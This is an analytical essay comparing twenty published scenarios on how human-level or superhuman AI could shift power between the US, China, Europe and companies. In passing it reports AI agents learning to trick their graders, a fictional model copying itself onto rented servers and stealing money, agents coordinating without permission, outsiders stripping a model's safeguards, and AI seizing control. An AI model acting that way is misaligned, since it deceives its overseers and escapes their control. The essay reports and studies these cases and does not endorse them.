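A lead from replication would probably last longer, because it depends on chips and China is unlikely to match American production before 2030. Rivals would soon have AI workers of similar quality, but far fewer of them. Results would not grow in proportion to the number of workers, though. Under the exponents that economists use to account for duplicated research, 26 times as many AI researchers supply only about 5 to 12 times as much research input.

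Leads from coupling would probably be shorter, because they rest mostly on software. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 in seven months, and open models trail the best hacking models by about as long. The exceptions would be leads in tools that depend on something rivals can't download. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on published protein measurements, but a navy could train a submarine detector on decades of secret recordings. A rival would have to steal those recordings or spend years making its own.

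A short lead may still be enough for coupling, because the target of a superior hacking tool would have little time to respond, even if it could build a similar tool six months later.

A lead in chips might also widen the lead in models and tools. Epoch notes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that companies with more chips can run more copies of their best AI to do their own research. It describes the gains so far as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expects that to change within a few years. If it does, the lags of 2026 would be a poor guide to later ones.

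## What do published scenarios say about these routes?

Growth models, battle equations and chip counts each cover one part of a contest for power. A scenario combines the parts into a story about who builds what, how rivals react and who ends up stronger. Since 2025, two policy institutes and an AI company have published 20 such scenarios. About half don't require AI to surpass human level, though most weren't written to explore what would happen if it stopped there.

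### How people write scenarios

Experts disagree so much about AI that a government can't safely plan for a single likely future. The American policy institute RAND has long used a technique called assumption-based planning, in which planners identify what a plan takes for granted and then look for signposts, early signs that an assumption is failing. For example, a finance ministry that relies on income tax assumes that people will keep earning wages. A steady fall in wages as a share of national income would be a signpost for that assumption.

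Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND drew on this technique in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). They reviewed the literature, drafted a handful of futures and discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They then reworked the drafts into eight scenarios. They chose the futures that would matter most, even if they were unlikely, because a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation. They asked each expert which future was most likely, but the report gives no tally of the answers. Most of the experts worked on AI, so the scenarios may neglect influences that AI specialists tend to overlook.

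*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is built mainly on whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. It has five scenarios, each with two endings. AI 2027 follows one forecast in great detail. RAND also uses scenarios in live exercises. In those that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*, participants face an AI-related crisis and discuss it with a simulated National Security Advisor. Such exercises can show how officials might react, which a scenario writer has to guess.

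None of these methods produces a probability. If a story depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 70 per cent chance of holding, the whole story has only a 17 per cent chance. Extra detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. A set of eight futures doesn't imply that each has a one-in-eight chance, because any of them could have been split in two.

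Agreement between scenario sets is weak evidence too, because the same people advise on several of them. CFG thanks Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on AI 2027, and Tom Davidson of Forethought. CFG also thanks Jeff Alstott of RAND, as do Pavel and colleagues.

### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task people can. In four of their futures, several actors are in a close race to build it, and in four others, a single actor leads. Within each group, the United States grows stronger in one future, its adversaries grow stronger in another, both grow weaker in a third, and AGI development halts in the fourth.

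In "Cold War 2", the United States and China build AGI of about equal quality, although each tries to deny the other chips and research. Building AGI is so expensive that only large companies and states can take part. Both countries deploy automated aircraft, ships and submarines while they argue over Taiwan and the South China Sea, so a miscalculation could start a war. Each also tries to make other countries dependent on its own AGI.

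The paper counts this as a gain for American adversaries because the United States starts ahead and ends at rough parity. The scenario relies mostly on replication, as both countries use AI throughout their economies and armed forces. Economic parity is hard to believe at present because China is short of chips, unless it got far more foreign chips or its manufacturing strength made up for having fewer AI workers.

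"The New '90s" is the most favourable future for the United States. AI is much better at finding software flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of AI development. Other countries fall more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, which brings massive growth and military gains. The United States then decides who else may use the technology.

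The scenario's name recalls the decade after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no equal. Even then, it did not disarm Russia's nuclear forces, so a repeat would be a very large strategic advantage but not a decisive one in Bostrom's sense. The scenario also makes large assumptions: that AGI obeys its operators, that controls on its spread work, and that the United States depends far less on other countries than it does now. The country currently depends on Dutch machines to make advanced chips.

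"Authoritarian Advantage" fits human-level AI better. In this scenario, China replaces low-skilled workers with robots and loyal AI, uses automated surveillance to single out dissidents, and sells similar systems abroad, while the United States struggles with unemployment and unrest. AI might also solve the "dictator's dilemma", in which subordinates tell a dictator what he wants to hear, though Pavel and colleagues presume that the AI would be truthful. In one of CFG's stories, agents learn in training to tell their evaluators what they want to hear, and a dictator's AI might learn the same habit.

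The darkest of the eight scenarios, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", does not require AGI. China sees a growing American lead in AI, fears permanent decline and takes radical action, perhaps against Taiwan. The paper compares this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor while under American economic pressure. It stresses that leaders' beliefs about AGI could cause a war, whatever the technology can actually do.

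The distinction between one leader and many is less useful for the replication route, because it concerns who develops AGI, not who can run it. A dozen countries might download the same model while one of them owned most of the chips. The AI workforce would then be highly centralised even though development was decentralised. The eight futures also don't include a separate one in which the United States and China both gain at everyone else's expense. The paper mentions this outcome but treats it as part of the others because one side usually gains more. It may be the most important future for a country in Europe or Africa to plan for.

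### Five stories with two endings each

In CFG's "Plateau", companies run short of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. In "A bright winter", the milder ending, AI share prices collapse while cheap, useful models spread. By 2029 most people treat AI as just another tool.

In the other ending, "Decentralised mayhem", a late breakthrough produces more reliable agents. An American company releases one openly, and outsiders remove its safeguards. The agents' hacking is unsophisticated, but they overwhelm shops, logistics firms and local governments through sheer numbers. This is the replication route with copies well below human level. The attacks do great damage but give the attackers no lasting control, and the companies that sell AI defences benefit most.

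In "Big AI", agents resemble capable interns who can handle projects lasting several hours but need frequent guidance. In its ending "Silicon blackmail", five American companies control the leading agents and the cloud services, phone systems and office software people use them with. Two have already suspended their European operations in a dispute over regulation. The other three hint that they may leave too, which could cripple Europe's competitiveness overnight. The European Union refuses to give in, and within weeks American companies begin pausing services.

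This is the clearest published example of a strategic advantage from AI below superhuman level. The companies have power because they are hard to replace, and faster growth contributes little. American growth rises by only one percentage point. With that extra point each year, and otherwise keeping pace with the rest of the world, the United States would need more than a century to raise its share of world output from a quarter to a half.

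The alternative ending, "The agent economy", supports this reading. In it, Europe has its own competitive model, which makes American companies' threat to withdraw much weaker. One company leaves and four stay.

In "Diplomacy", a commercial model called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000 before its developer shuts it down. The theft is small, but it frightens governments into cooperating. In "Licensed utopia", researchers learn to control superhuman systems, a treaty restricts advanced AI to licensed companies, and world economic growth reaches 7 per cent a year.

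"Unstable pause" is more relevant to human-level AI. In this scenario, one company has a system by 2031 with the research intuition of a specialised scientist. It can run tens of thousands of copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. 20,000 copies would match the thinking time of a million scientists, although their laboratory experiments would take as long as ever. The United States and China have agreed not to release such systems, but each starts a limited government programme that officials describe as confidence-building. Generals on both sides race to get as much science as they can from these programmes.

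In "Arms race", China steals American models, and the two countries attack each other's data centre power supplies. China then moves against Taiwan because it expects the United States to have superhuman AI before 2029. The result is either a war run largely by automated systems or a nuclear standoff that ends with the United States, China and the European Union monitoring one another. "Take-off" explicitly involves superhuman AI, which either manages a very rich world or seizes control of it.

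The stories begin in mid-2025, so readers can already compare their early chapters with real events, which have so far mixed elements from several of the stories. In "Plateau", AI progress levels off by late 2026, which has not happened. In "Big AI", Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027, whereas Epoch AI has found an average lag of seven months. In "Take-off", agents have by mid-2026 sped up overall innovation at the leading companies by half, but Anthropic's own figures for August suggest a gain of about a third at most. "Diplomacy" puts its rogue AI incident in late 2027, but OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission in July 2026.

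### From having AGI to having power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and examines how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. It defines AGI as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, so its analysis is directly relevant to AI that is not superhuman. Its central claim is that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not find any. For instance, an agent that costs $22 an hour and takes three hours to do a job costs $66, more than a $50-an-hour employee who finishes it in one hour.

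CNAS names five ways in which AGI could shift power:

- It could raise economic growth and productive capacity.
- It could give one country more influence over the world's information.
- It could provide new military capabilities.
- It could be badly misaligned or escape control.
- It could have political effects that follow from the other changes.

Replication is most directly relevant to economic growth, and coupling to military capabilities. Losing control of AGI could weaken the country that built it, so building it first might be a disadvantage.

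The analysis then follows policymakers through four phases, in which both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and finally both do. CNAS accepts that the phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. Blurring seems likely for human-level AI, given how uneven present systems' abilities are. An intelligence agency might learn that a rival's AI could do accounting and programming but not procurement, and still be unable to tell which phase the two countries were in. If Chinese developers stay only months behind, the phase in which only one country has AGI would also be short. CNAS itself advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

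CNAS also questions whether the United States and China are both racing to AGI. Beijing is giving AGI higher priority, but China's AI community doesn't focus on it as Silicon Valley does, and might never do so. If China concentrated on putting good AI into factories, it could lose a race to AGI and still do well with human-level systems.

### An AI company's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures that depend on American policy. In one, the United States closes gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from training on American models' answers. By 2028, its AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. In the other, the government fails to act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

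Anthropic stands to benefit from the policies it recommends, which would hold back its Chinese competitors and help American companies sell AI abroad. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but it may have influenced the company's choice of the two futures it describes, neither of which shows an American lead turning out badly.

RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" starts from almost exactly the position Anthropic recommends, with the United States ahead, the gap widening and China short of chips. Anthropic expects such a lead to deter aggression, but in the paper Pavel and colleagues describe how it could provoke an attack. Both could be right at different times, because a rival that expects to be hopelessly behind in two years has reason to act now, but has reason to be careful once it is that far behind.

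Anthropic's best evidence for the value of being first comes from its Mythos Preview model, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. A hostile government with the same head start could have exploited those flaws instead. Anthropic also claims that a state could deploy new AI capabilities in weeks, including autonomous targeting and drone swarms. This is plausible for hacking, but armed forces have struggled to absorb even simpler tools, and building drone swarms requires factories.

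The scenario in which China stays close is a better guide to competition between countries with human-level AI. In it, China's models are slightly worse, but its companies and armed forces adopt them faster, and its exporters sell cheap systems that are good enough for much of the world. Anthropic calls model quality the most important front in the competition but accepts that wider use could outweigh lower quality.

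### Dominance, extinction or replacement

These differences stem from broader disagreements about what AI can do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' statements into three positions.

| Doctrine | What its supporters expect |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power |
| Extinction | People lose control of superintelligence, which kills or permanently disempowers them |
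| Replacement | AI takes over many human tasks without overturning the political and economic order |

Under the dominance doctrine, access to the best AI decides nearly everything. AI automates AI research, so a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then develops new weapons and uses them, or threatens to use them, to shut down every other AI programme. CNAS takes almost the opposite view, that converting AGI into power is a separate and uncertain task.

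The doctrine depends heavily on AI surpassing human level. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of months could be decisive because it might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Without that jump, the same lead would matter much less.

The replacement doctrine has no obvious place for a country that uses human-level AI workers to outgrow its rivals, or for companies that can coerce a continent, because its supporters generally expect AI to leave the geopolitical order intact. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between doctrines are porous and that many experts hedge between positions, but their scheme lacks a category for people who think AI could rearrange power without becoming superintelligent. Several of the capabilities they list under dominance, such as drone swarms and automated industry, might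 not need superintelligence.

### Which scenarios need more than human-level AI?

The table compares all 20 stories. The first eight rows come from Pavel and colleagues, the next ten from CFG and the last two from Anthropic. None of them writes about replication or coupling by name, so the entries for the routes are an interpretation.

| Scenario | AI it needs | Route | Who gains power | Economic position | Pace |
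|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Human level | Replication | US and allies | Allies pull ahead | Rapid adoption |
| Cold War 2 | Human level | Replication | China, relative to the US | Rough parity | Undated race |
| The Wild Frontier | Human level, some superhuman | Both | Companies and non-state groups | Chaotic competition | Rapid |
| The Corked Bottle | Close to human level | Neither | Nobody | Little change | Slowed by treaty |
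| The New '90s | Human level or above | Both | US government | Massive US growth | Lead of over a year |
| Authoritarian Advantage | Human level | Replication | China | US growth suffers | Rapid adoption |
| The AGI Coup | Superhuman | Beyond both | AI systems | AI controls much of it | Rapid |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Present level | Fear of either | Unclear | China short of chips | Before AGI |
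| A bright winter | Below human level | Neither | Nobody in particular | Gradual, shared gains | Slow, to 2029 |
| Decentralised mayhem | Below human level | Replication | Hackers, then security companies | Small firms pay for protection | Months, from late 2027 |
| The agent economy | Capable intern | Replication | US companies, with European rivals | Modest growth | By late 2028 |
| Silicon blackmail | Capable intern | Replication | Five US companies | Europe dependent | By late 2028 |
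| Licensed utopia | Superhuman | Beyond both | Licensed companies | World growth of 7% | By 2032 |
| Unstable pause | Human level, very fast | Replication | US and China | Gains held back | By 2031 |
| Hot war | About human level, strong at hacking | Both | Unclear | War damage | By mid-2028 |
| Multipolar world | About human level, strong at hacking | Both | US, China and EU | Commercial AI restricted | By late 2029 |
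| The cognitive revolution | Superhuman | Beyond both | AI systems, with some human control | Double-digit growth | By 2032 |
| Loss of control | Superhuman | Beyond both | AI systems | People lose control of it | A day, in 2032 |
| US 12–24 months ahead | Top-scientist level or above | Both | US and allies | US AI underpins the world economy | By 2028 |
| China close behind | Slightly behind the best | Replication | China | Cheap Chinese AI spreads | By 2028 |

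About half of these scenarios would still work if AI stayed at human level, including "Cold War 2", "Authoritarian Advantage", "Silicon blackmail" and Anthropic's scenario in which China is close behind. No one dominates the world completely in any of them. Actors gain an advantage by making others depend on their AI, by using AI more widely than their rivals, or by controlling their own populations at lower cost. A milder version of "The Wild Frontier" would also work. Some of its actors build superhuman systems, but widely available human-level AI could cause a lot of trouble without them.

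"The New '90s" probably describes a degree of American dominance that requires more than AGI as the paper defines it. If the United States alone had AGI for a year and grew by 18 per cent while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, its share of world output would rise only from 25 to about 28 per cent. To dominate through human-level AI, the United States would have to keep its lead in using AI for many years. To dominate sooner, it would need AI that could make discoveries that large teams of good scientists could not make in the same time. Anthropic's more favourable scenario has the same problem, because it requires a lead of one or two years to give the United States an overwhelming advantage.

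The war scenarios depend more on what people expect AI to become than on what it can already do. The drones and hacking tools in "Hot war" don't have to be superhuman, but China attacks because it believes that superhuman AI is coming and will make American power permanent. If both governments were confident that AI would stay at human level, China would have much less reason to attack before it was too late.
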